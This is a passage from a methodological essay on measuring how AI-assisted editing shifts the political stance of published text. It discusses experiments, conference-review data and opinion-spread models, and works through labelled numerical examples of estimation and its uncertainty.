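Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but the warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the AI text. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position reduced the exaggeration only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). The warning may have failed partly because people scrutinize polished prose less. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) cites research in which AI-assisted text seemed more readable, which can make writers more confident and less inclined to edit.

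### When people choose how much help to use

In their trial on money and happiness, Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned 45 of the 100 participants to write without AI and let the other 55 decide how to use a chatbot, gpt-4o-mini. Of those 55, 28 used it little or not at all for text, meaning they estimated that it wrote less than 40 percent of their essay. The other 27 were heavy users. The researchers checked the participants' estimates against the chat transcripts.

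GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. The 68.9 percent rise in neutral essays among heavy users is relative to the control group, so if 30 percent of the control essays were neutral, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would be. The estimate is rough because the study had so few people. The reported test statistic (t = 2.44) implies a range of about 12 to 125 percent, if the control group's share is treated as exact.

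The study randomly assigned who had a chatbot, but not who used it heavily. People without a firm opinion may be more willing to let a chatbot write for them, and they might have written a neutral essay even without one. The table shows the share of neutral essays in each group for two invented situations.

| Situation | No chatbot (45) | Light users (28) | Heavy users (27) | Everyone with a chatbot (55) |
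|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes essays neutral | 30% | 30% | 51% | 40% |
| Undecided people choose heavy use | 30% | 10% | 51% | 30% |

Comparing heavy users with the control group gives the same result in both rows, although AI has no effect in the second. Comparing all 55 people with all 45 keeps the groups random and shows a difference of 10 points in the first row and none in the second, but people who barely used the chatbot make the effect look smaller.

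The embeddings of the light users' essays resembled those of the control group's, which is some evidence against the second row. If undecided people had mostly moved into the heavy group, the light users should have been unusually opinionated. But embeddings are a poor guide to stance, and 28 people is a small sample.

The heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the control group. An author's satisfaction with a published text is therefore weak evidence that it says what they would have said without AI.

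The move toward neutrality is the opposite of what Röttger and colleagues found, since their readers thought AI-assisted paragraphs were more extreme. The results may differ because Röttger and colleagues' models always worked from a position the writer had already stated, whereas participants in the other trial could ask the chatbot an open question, which invites an answer that covers both sides. The topics and measures of stance also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test. A corpus of edited posts resembles only the situation in Röttger and colleagues' study.

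### Reviews from a real conference

Researchers can avoid simulation by studying texts that people submitted. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with reviews for ICLR 2026. The AI detector Pangram had classified 21 percent of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. They selected about 9,000 papers with at least one review of each kind and compared one human review with one AI-classified review of each paper.

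The AI-classified reviews gave an average score of 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. The gap is 0.30 points, or 7 percent, not the full point stated in the paper's abstract. Even if AI caused the whole gap, at a prevalence of 21 percent it would raise the conference's average score by only 0.06 points (0.30 × 0.21).

Human and AI-classified reviews differed much more in their criteria than in their scores. About 17 percent of human reviews praised a paper's clarity, and AI-classified reviews did so about a third less often. Human reviews were 58 percent more likely to criticize a lack of clarity. AI-classified reviews were 136 percent more likely to mention reproducibility and 84 percent more likely to mention scalability. A study that measured only the scores would have missed most of this change in what reviewers appear to value. However, GPT-4o labeled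 the criteria, and it may detect them more easily in AI prose.

Comparing two reviews of the same paper removes differences in the quality of the papers, but two different people wrote the reviews. If reviewer A used AI and reviewer B didn't, the gap is

(A with AI − A without AI) + (A without AI − B).

Only the first bracket is an effect of AI. The second is self-selection, which is a concern because Liang and colleagues found more AI text in late reviews and in reviews whose writers felt less confident. If the reviewers who used AI would have given an average score of 4.30 without it (an invented figure), AI accounts for 0.13 of the 0.30 points. It might account for none, since a reviewer can choose a score and have the chatbot write only the text.

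The detector also makes mistakes, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Let e be the share of AI-classified reviews that people wrote and h the share of human-classified reviews that AI wrote. If the mistakes are unrelated to the scores, then

measured gap = (1 − e − h) × true gap.

With error rates of 5 and 10 percent, a measured gap of 0.30 would mean a true gap of 0.35. Errors correlated with the scores are more serious. If the detector flags formal human prose as AI and formal reviewers happen to be generous, these errors can produce a gap where AI had no effect.

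The comparison also leaves out the reviews that most resemble an edited corpus. Pangram found partial AI use in another 39 percent of reviews, but Abdulhai and colleagues compared only the fully human-written and fully AI-generated ones. The conference organizers know who wrote each review, so they could run a better comparison by checking each reviewer's scores against other reviewers' scores for the same papers, before and after that person began using AI.

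### Effects on the writer's own opinion

Writing with a chatbot might change an author's mind, which can't happen when a model rewrites an old post. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite evidence that people express different opinions when they write with an opinionated model, including an experiment in *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, by Jakesch and colleagues (2023).

A change in someone's text doesn't prove that their belief changed. To test whether it did, researchers can randomly assign writers to assistants that lean in opposite directions, then ask for their opinions later, away from the assistant. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, in 52 percent of the cases where writers preferred the AI text, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The AI text may have expressed an existing opinion better, or the writers may have adopted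 the opinion in it. Asking them to rate the proposal again afterward would help show which happened.

The difference matters for a population estimate because a changed opinion also affects posts that the person writes without AI. In the invented gun-control example, AI editing raised the average score by 0.012. If the people behind a fifth of all posts also became 0.03 more favorable, the average would rise by another 0.006, which αδ would not include.

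### Effects on readers

AI-assisted text can also change the minds of people who never use a chatbot. In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political proposals on a 100-point scale before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further toward the paragraph's position than human ones did. The difference was 2.87 points when AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and undetectable when AI had changed this only a little.

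Röttger and colleagues link the extra persuasion to the distortion. But AI changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so the human writing in the high-distortion comparison was also weaker. Better prose could explain some of AI's advantage, whether or not the opinion changed.

A platform can influence readers without editing the post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the Grok model adds context, and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4 percent opposed it. The researchers traced the imbalance to one guideline in X's prompt, an instruction to provide insights that challenge mainstream narratives. Here α is zero because AI hasn't modified the post.

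### How a shift could spread

To study what happens when these influences accumulate, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an established mathematical model of how opinions spread. Each person i starts with an opinion xᵢ(0). At every step, their new opinion is a weighted average of that starting opinion and the opinions in the posts they see:

xᵢ(t+1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t).

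Here λ is stubbornness, Wᵢⱼ is person j's share of the influence on person i, and yⱼ is the opinion in j's post after AI edits it. The simple editing rule from earlier moves every opinion x a fixed fraction 1 − m of the way toward the AI's neutral point ν, so y = mx + (1 − m)ν.

If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, we can follow the average alone. It starts at a₀ and settles at the value a that no longer changes from one step to the next:

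a = λa₀ + (1 − λ)[ma + (1 − m)ν].

Solving for the change gives

a − a₀ = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × (1 − m)(ν − a₀).

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − a₀), is the average direct shift. The fraction in front of it is the amplification factor, which gives the earlier figure of about 1.6 when λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8.

For example, let a₀ be 0.5 and ν be 0.8. The direct shift starts at 0.06. The average opinion rises to 0.542 after one step and 0.566 after two, and settles at 0.595. The published posts then average 0.636, because AI also edits the new opinions. Of the posts' total rise of 0.136, 0.095 comes from changed opinions and 0.041 from direct editing. A corpus of old posts would give a δ of 0.06, which is higher than the direct effect of 0.041 by then and less than half of the total rise.

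Amplification isn't inevitable. With λ = 0.6 and the same m, people mostly keep their original views, so the factor is about 0.6 and the average opinion moves less than the direct shift.

The simulations drop some of these simplifications. The researchers used part of the Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections, and estimated the AI's effect on each opinion from measurements of gemma-3-12b-it's edits. Sixty percent of users had AI and ran every post through it. For abortion, they also varied how stubborn users were and how many began in favor. The long-run shift was larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when users began almost evenly split and the AI's edits favored the smaller side. The highest ratio of long-run to direct shift in these runs was the 8.9 mentioned earlier.

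The ratio of the long-run shift to the direct shift can be high even when both shifts are small. In the simple version, λ = 0.1 and m = 0.99 give a ratio of 8.3, but if the average opinion starts 0.3 below the neutral point, the direct shift is 0.003 and the long-run shift is only 0.025.

Both 1.6 and 8.9 are model results. Experiments with people support the Friedkin–Johnsen model when no AI is involved, but the stubbornness values are assumptions, and real users don't run every post through a chatbot, so neither number is a reliable multiplier for a measured αδ. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study on a real platform. One design would give an editing assistant to randomly chosen communities and track the members who don't use it, since any shift in their posts must have come from other people's posts.

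## How far do these choices move the estimate?

The choice of model, instruction and editing depth can change the estimate severalfold, even when α is correct and the scorer makes no errors. Much of this sensitivity comes from using a single δ for a population that edits in many different ways.

### One δ for many kinds of editing

The remedy is to measure δ separately for each editing condition c and weight it by w(c), the share of AI-modified texts that people produced under that condition:

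δ = Σ w(c) × δ(c).

Here is an invented example with three tasks.

| Task | Share of AI-modified texts | δ | Share × δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 60% | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Rewriting | 30% | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| Drafting | 10% | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| All tasks | 100% | | 0.042 |

If α is 0.20, AI editing shifts the population's average stance by 0.20 × 0.042 = 0.0084. A researcher would report 0.004 from a corpus of only polished texts and 0.024, six times as much, from a corpus of only drafts. Giving the three tasks equal weight produces 0.013, which is more than 50% too high.

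Drafting accounts for 10 percent of the texts but 29 percent of the effect. If ten percentage points of use moved from polishing to drafting, δ would rise to 0.052. That changes the estimate about as much as raising α from 0.20 to 0.25, so measuring α to within a percentage point is of little use if the weights are guesses.

The weights can even change the sign of δ. If polishing lowered scores by 0.02 instead of raising them, δ would be +0.018 with the shares in the table, but −0.001 with 80 percent polishing, 15 percent rewriting and 5 percent drafting.

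Effects may differ less across real conditions than across these invented ones. Röttger and colleagues averaged the size of AI's effect over 20 ratings that readers gave on 100-point scales, such as how confident or clear a writer seemed. The average was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, and 10.2 when it had bullet points. When it had the writer's full paragraph, the average was 6.0 points if it was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it. The largest effect is a little over twice the smallest, and "rewrite" changed impressions less than "improve" did, so researchers can't assume that real effects will follow the order in the table. These ratings mix style with opinion, though, and stance alone could vary more.

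The experiment gave ratings, bullet points and paragraphs equal shares, which makes the overall average about 8.7. If two thirds of assisted texts began as full texts, roughly the share Chatterji and colleagues found in requests to ChatGPT, the average would be about 7. Averages for Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT were all between 8.6 and 8.8, so the choice of model hardly affected this measure.

Researchers also have to decide which population α describes. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by centrality, meaning how many well-linked sites link to them. In August 2026, AI-generated or AI-edited text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central group and 27.5 percent in the least central. The most central group includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and the least central includes small businesses and personal sites. With a δ of 0.042, the shift would be 0.005 in the first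 group and 0.012 in the second. A study of what people read rather than publish should give heavily visited pages more weight, which would probably lower α.

### Errors in α and δ can cancel

When the same reference texts supply both α and δ, an unrealistic instruction distorts both. The derivation below is original and does not come from a published study. It starts from the one-word estimate of α, which Holzwarth and colleagues write in an equivalent form:

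α = (f − p) / (q − p).

Here f is the share of current texts that contain the word, p is the share of human texts that do, and q is the share of AI-modified texts that do.

Suppose real edits are lighter than the edits in the corpus. Let k be the fraction of the corpus's change in word use that real edits produce, and let g be the fraction of its stance shift. The word then appears in a share p + k(q − p) of the real AI-modified texts, so the estimator returns kα instead of α. The corpus returns a shift of δ, but the true shift is gδ. Dividing the estimated effect by the true effect gives

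(kα × δ) / (α × gδ) = k / g.

The table shows three cases in which the true α is 0.20 and the corpus gives a δ of 0.08.

| Real edits, compared with the corpus | Estimated α | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the word change, half the stance shift | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Half the word change, a quarter of the stance shift | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Half the word change, all of the stance shift | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

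In the first row, α is half its true value and δ is twice its true value, so their product is correct. In the second row, the product is twice its true value. The third row could occur if light edits remove hedges as thoroughly as heavy edits do.

Improving only one of the two numbers can therefore make the estimate worse. In the first case, replacing the estimated α with the true 0.20 but keeping the δ of 0.08 would raise the result from the correct 0.008 to 0.016.

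The errors cancel only if the estimate of α falls as editing gets lighter. Holzwarth and colleagues count texts that contain at least one word from a large group, so their estimate is much less sensitive to the depth of editing. Suppose heavy editing adds an average of six such words to a text and editing half as deep adds three. If the number added follows a Poisson distribution, 95 percent of the lightly edited texts still gain at least one. The estimate of α falls by only 5 percent while δ remains twice its true value, so the product is 1.9 times the true effect.

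The estimate of α can depend strongly on the assumed kind of editing. In a working paper, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) analyzed 398,296 abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. Lee also had models from three providers produce 1,437 abstracts by drafting from titles, polishing, rewriting or translating. The estimated share of 2026 abstracts that AI had processed was 77 to 97 percent if authors' use of models resembled the drafting prompts, and 66 to 90 percent if it resembled the rewriting prompts. With uncertainty included, the drafting range was 58 percent to above 100 percent.

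Polishing alone couldn't explain the data, however common it was. The Korean verb for "suggest" appeared in 21.4 percent of the 2026 abstracts, while the earlier trend predicted 5.3 percent. If polishing every abstract raised that share to 12 percent, for example (an invented figure), it would still be far below 21.4 percent. Many authors may have used AI only for polishing, but others must have used it more heavily. Word frequencies can therefore rule out some sets of usage weights, although they can't identify the right one.

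### Carrying the uncertainty through

Scoring more posts reduces the sampling error but not the other errors. The next table continues the example with an estimate of 0.0084, using invented standard errors. Each margin shows how much uncertainty one source of error adds to the final estimate.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of originals | 0.002 in δ | ±0.0008 |
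| Choice of prompt wordings | 0.009 in δ | ±0.0035 |
| Choice of models | 0.006 in δ | ±0.0024 |
| Correction of scorer error | 0.010 in δ | ±0.0039 |
| Estimate of α | 0.015 in α | ±0.0012 |
| All sources, if independent | | ±0.0060 |

The full interval runs from 0.0024 to 0.0144, but accounting only for the choice of originals would narrow it to 0.0076 to 0.0092.

In practice, the errors aren't independent, because α and δ share a corpus. Their covariance enters the variance of the product:

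var(αδ) ≈ α² var(δ) + δ² var(α) + 2αδ cov(α, δ).

Repeating the whole analysis many times on resampled data takes care of this term:

1. Draw originals with replacement, keeping all the edits of each original together.
2. Within each task, draw models and prompt wordings in the same way.
3. Draw the published texts again, then calculate α and δ from the same set of drawn edits.
4. Draw the human-labeled pairs again and recalculate the scorer correction.
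5. Multiply α by δ and store the result.

The interval is the middle 95 percent of the stored results. In step 3, a draw with unusually heavy edits tends to give a low α and a high δ, and their effects on the estimate partly cancel, as they would in a real study. Drawing separate edits for α and δ would lose this connection.

Resampling only three prompt wordings makes the interval too narrow, because the same few values keep coming up. The regression that Tsirtsis and colleagues used works better here because it estimates how much wordings vary in general. However, they fitted it separately for each model, so their intervals don't include variation between models. An interval should include that variation when the models stand in for the unknown mixture a population uses, but not when everyone on a platform uses the same built-in assistant.

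The unit of resampling matters too. Lee resampled whole journals because abstracts from the same journal resemble each other. For social media posts, the equivalent would be whole authors or threads. To keep words that stood out by chance from inflating the result, Lee picked the telltale words using half the journals and measured them in the other half. A stance study that highlights the topic with the largest shift needs the same precaution.

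Visokay and colleagues estimated prevalence and detector error rates in one statistical model. They let false-positive rates differ by language, type of website, centrality and text length, and let error rates change after their control period, which ended before 2022. Their prevalence interval for August 2026, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, therefore includes uncertainty about the detectors. A stance scorer's error rates could go into the same kind of model.

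The interval should not include uncertainty about the usage weights, because that would require a probability for each set of weights, and the available data on what people ask chatbots to do are too coarse to provide one. In the example, the estimate is 0.0062 with 80 percent polishing, 15 percent rewriting and 5 percent drafting, and 0.0118 with 40, 35 and 25 percent. The published result could be given as 0.0084, with an interval of 0.0024 to 0.0144 at the central weights, and point estimates from 0.006 to 0.012 across plausible weights.

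### Checks on the whole estimate

The checks below start with errors that occur even without AI and end with errors that come from generating a corpus at all.

| Check | Correct result | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Years before ChatGPT | No AI effect | Old differences in style, gradual drift |
| Mixtures with known α and δ | The planted effect | Faulty estimator, wrong editing depth |
| Topics with no expected shift | A δ of zero | Scorer that reacts to AI style |
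| Models left out of the corpus | Their true α and δ | Dependence on particular models |
| Methods without generated texts | A compatible estimate | Unrealistic prompts |

The placebo test on years before ChatGPT should cover the whole calculation. Even with matched baselines, Wu and Yao found a false α of 4 to 5 percent in publications from 2021. Multiplying 0.045 by a δ of 0.042 gives a false shift of 0.0019, nearly a quarter of the 0.0084 shift in the example.

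An error of that size would hide a real effect in some populations. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports AI use in 4.56 percent of opinion pieces at three reputable newspapers between June and September 2025. With the same δ, that is also a shift of 0.0019. The detector in that study did much better on a placebo test, flagging 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, or 0.10 percent. It labeled 86.5 percent of the AI use in opinion pieces as mixed, but a mixed article could be one that AI polished or one in which AI drafted a few paragraphs, so the label isn't enough to set the weights.

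The placebo test also has to extend the trend by as many years as the real estimate does. An estimate for 2026 that relies on a trend through 2022 extends it by four years, so a placebo test that extends it by one year is too easy to pass. Lee tested extensions of one, two, three and four years using only data from before ChatGPT, and found false excesses of 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points for single words.

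Liang and colleagues tested their estimator on mixtures with a known α, and researchers can extend this test to stance by using a known δ as well. For example, they could replace 2,000 of 10,000 posts from 2022 (α = 0.2) with edited versions that human annotators judge to shift stance by 0.04 on average (δ = 0.04). The full calculation should return 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008. The edits should come from prompts that the reference corpus doesn't use, and some should be much lighter than the reference edits. Otherwise the test can't detect the linked errors described above.

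A purely numerical simulation, like the one Holzwarth and colleagues used, is less demanding. It can show that a method recovers α when its assumptions hold, but not that real writing meets those assumptions.

**Topics with no expected shift.** Such topics are hard to find, because some models make posts more positive about almost anything. A choice between two similar things works better than a single target. For example, researchers could score posts by fans of two rival football clubs according to which club each post favors. A model that makes all the posts friendlier has no obvious reason to favor either club. If the edits still shift the average by 0.015, the scorer is probably reacting to style, or the model has an unexpected preference. Human labels can distinguish between these explanations. If the scorer is the cause and makes the same error on gun control, δ in the example falls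 from 0.042 to 0.027 and the population shift falls from 0.0084 to 0.0054.

**Models left out of the corpus.** Researchers can build the reference from all models but one, apply it to texts edited by the missing model, and repeat this for each model. The newest model is the most important one to leave out. In the Korean abstracts, the verb for "contribute" fell from 11.9 percent of abstracts in 2025 to 7.8 percent in 2026, while the word for "mere" rose to 12.3 percent, against an expected 1.1 percent. Lee found this turnover consistent with a change of model generation. Researchers using a reference built only from older models could mistake it for a decline in AI use.

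Excess-word counts, which don't require generated texts, give a lower bound on α. If a corpus-based α falls below that bound, at least one of the two methods is wrong. For the 2026 Korean abstracts, Lee found a bound of 33.0 percent with one set of words, but only 14.7 percent with words that three language models all classified as stylistic. The higher bound may therefore partly reflect changes in research topics.

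The estimator from Holzwarth and colleagues gave 72.1 percent on the same abstracts, within the 66 to 90 percent range for the rewriting scenario. This agreement is encouraging because only one of the two methods needs prompts. But both estimates would be too high if authors had started copying AI vocabulary.

Researchers can use excess words to check α but not the stance shift. To check the shift, they could compare places where a writing tool launched with places where it didn't. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studies a petition site that offered AI drafting in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada but not in the control countries. The share of petitions classified as AI-generated rose sharply in the countries with the tool. In a smaller sample of 417 petitions, the share was 9.4 percent before access and 53.3 percent afterward.

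The study measured writing quality and persuasiveness rather than stance, but its design would allow a direct test of stance shifts. With the invented δ of 0.12 for drafts and a rise of 44 percentage points in AI use, the predicted shift is 0.44 × 0.12 = 0.053. Researchers could compare this with the change in stance in countries that had the tool, minus the change in those that didn't. The two values could differ even if the corpus is right, because a drafting tool may also attract people who would never have written a petition by themselves.

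### Studies that cover part of the chain

A limited search found no published study that combines a paired corpus with measured prevalence and usage weights to estimate a population shift in stance or values. Several studies cover part of this process.

Tsirtsis and colleagues come closest to answering this for stance, but they simulated the population. They assumed the share of users who let AI edit their posts and drew the users' starting opinions at random from two groups centered on 0.25 and 0.75.

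Abdulhai and colleagues have both paired edits and a prevalence figure, but the edits are of student essays on self-driving cars and the 21 percent prevalence is for conference reviews. Multiplying the shift measured in the edits by that prevalence would therefore not describe any real population.

For style, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* measures both the change in published writing and the effect of AI rewriting. It tracks the variance of writing complexity in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer-science abstracts. The variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, although the decline in the abstracts had begun earlier. In a separate experiment, models rewrote 1,000 older texts from each of two sources, Reddit and arXiv, the preprint site that hosts the abstracts. Across the paper's datasets and models, rewriting reduced the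 variance by 21 to 50 percent.

The paper presents the trend and the experiment as complementary evidence, but it is possible to connect them. If AI users' originals are as varied as everyone else's, the population's variance after editing is

V = (1 − α)V₀ + αV₁ + α(1 − α)m²,

where V₀ is the variance of unedited texts, V₁ is the variance of edited texts, and m is the difference between their averages. Let V₀ be 1, α be 0.20 and V₁ be 0.65, a reduction within the reported range. If the two averages are the same, V falls to 0.93. If they differ by half a standard deviation, it falls only to 0.97, because the gap between edited and unedited texts adds variance of its own. A trend could therefore look small even if the model made each edited text much more conventional. The same formula applies to the spread of stance scores.

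In a further test, AI use predicted later changes in variance for the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is weak evidence for a direct effect of editing, because the test used the previous 20 months of data, while an edited story affects the variance in the month it is posted.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also combines a comparison of papers from two periods with 3,000 pairs of human texts and AI-improved versions. Twenty experts rated the reading experience for a sample of the pairs, and the improved texts seemed clearer and more exciting to them. Like the study of linguistic diversity, it measures how the writing changed rather than which positions it supports.

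Newspaper opinion pages would be a practical place to run the full chain, since their archives are dated and their articles usually take clear positions. Researchers would still need a paired corpus of opinion pieces and evidence of how columnists use AI. With AI use near 5 percent, they would also have to calculate the effect from α and δ, because a shift of about 0.002 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in what newspapers publish.
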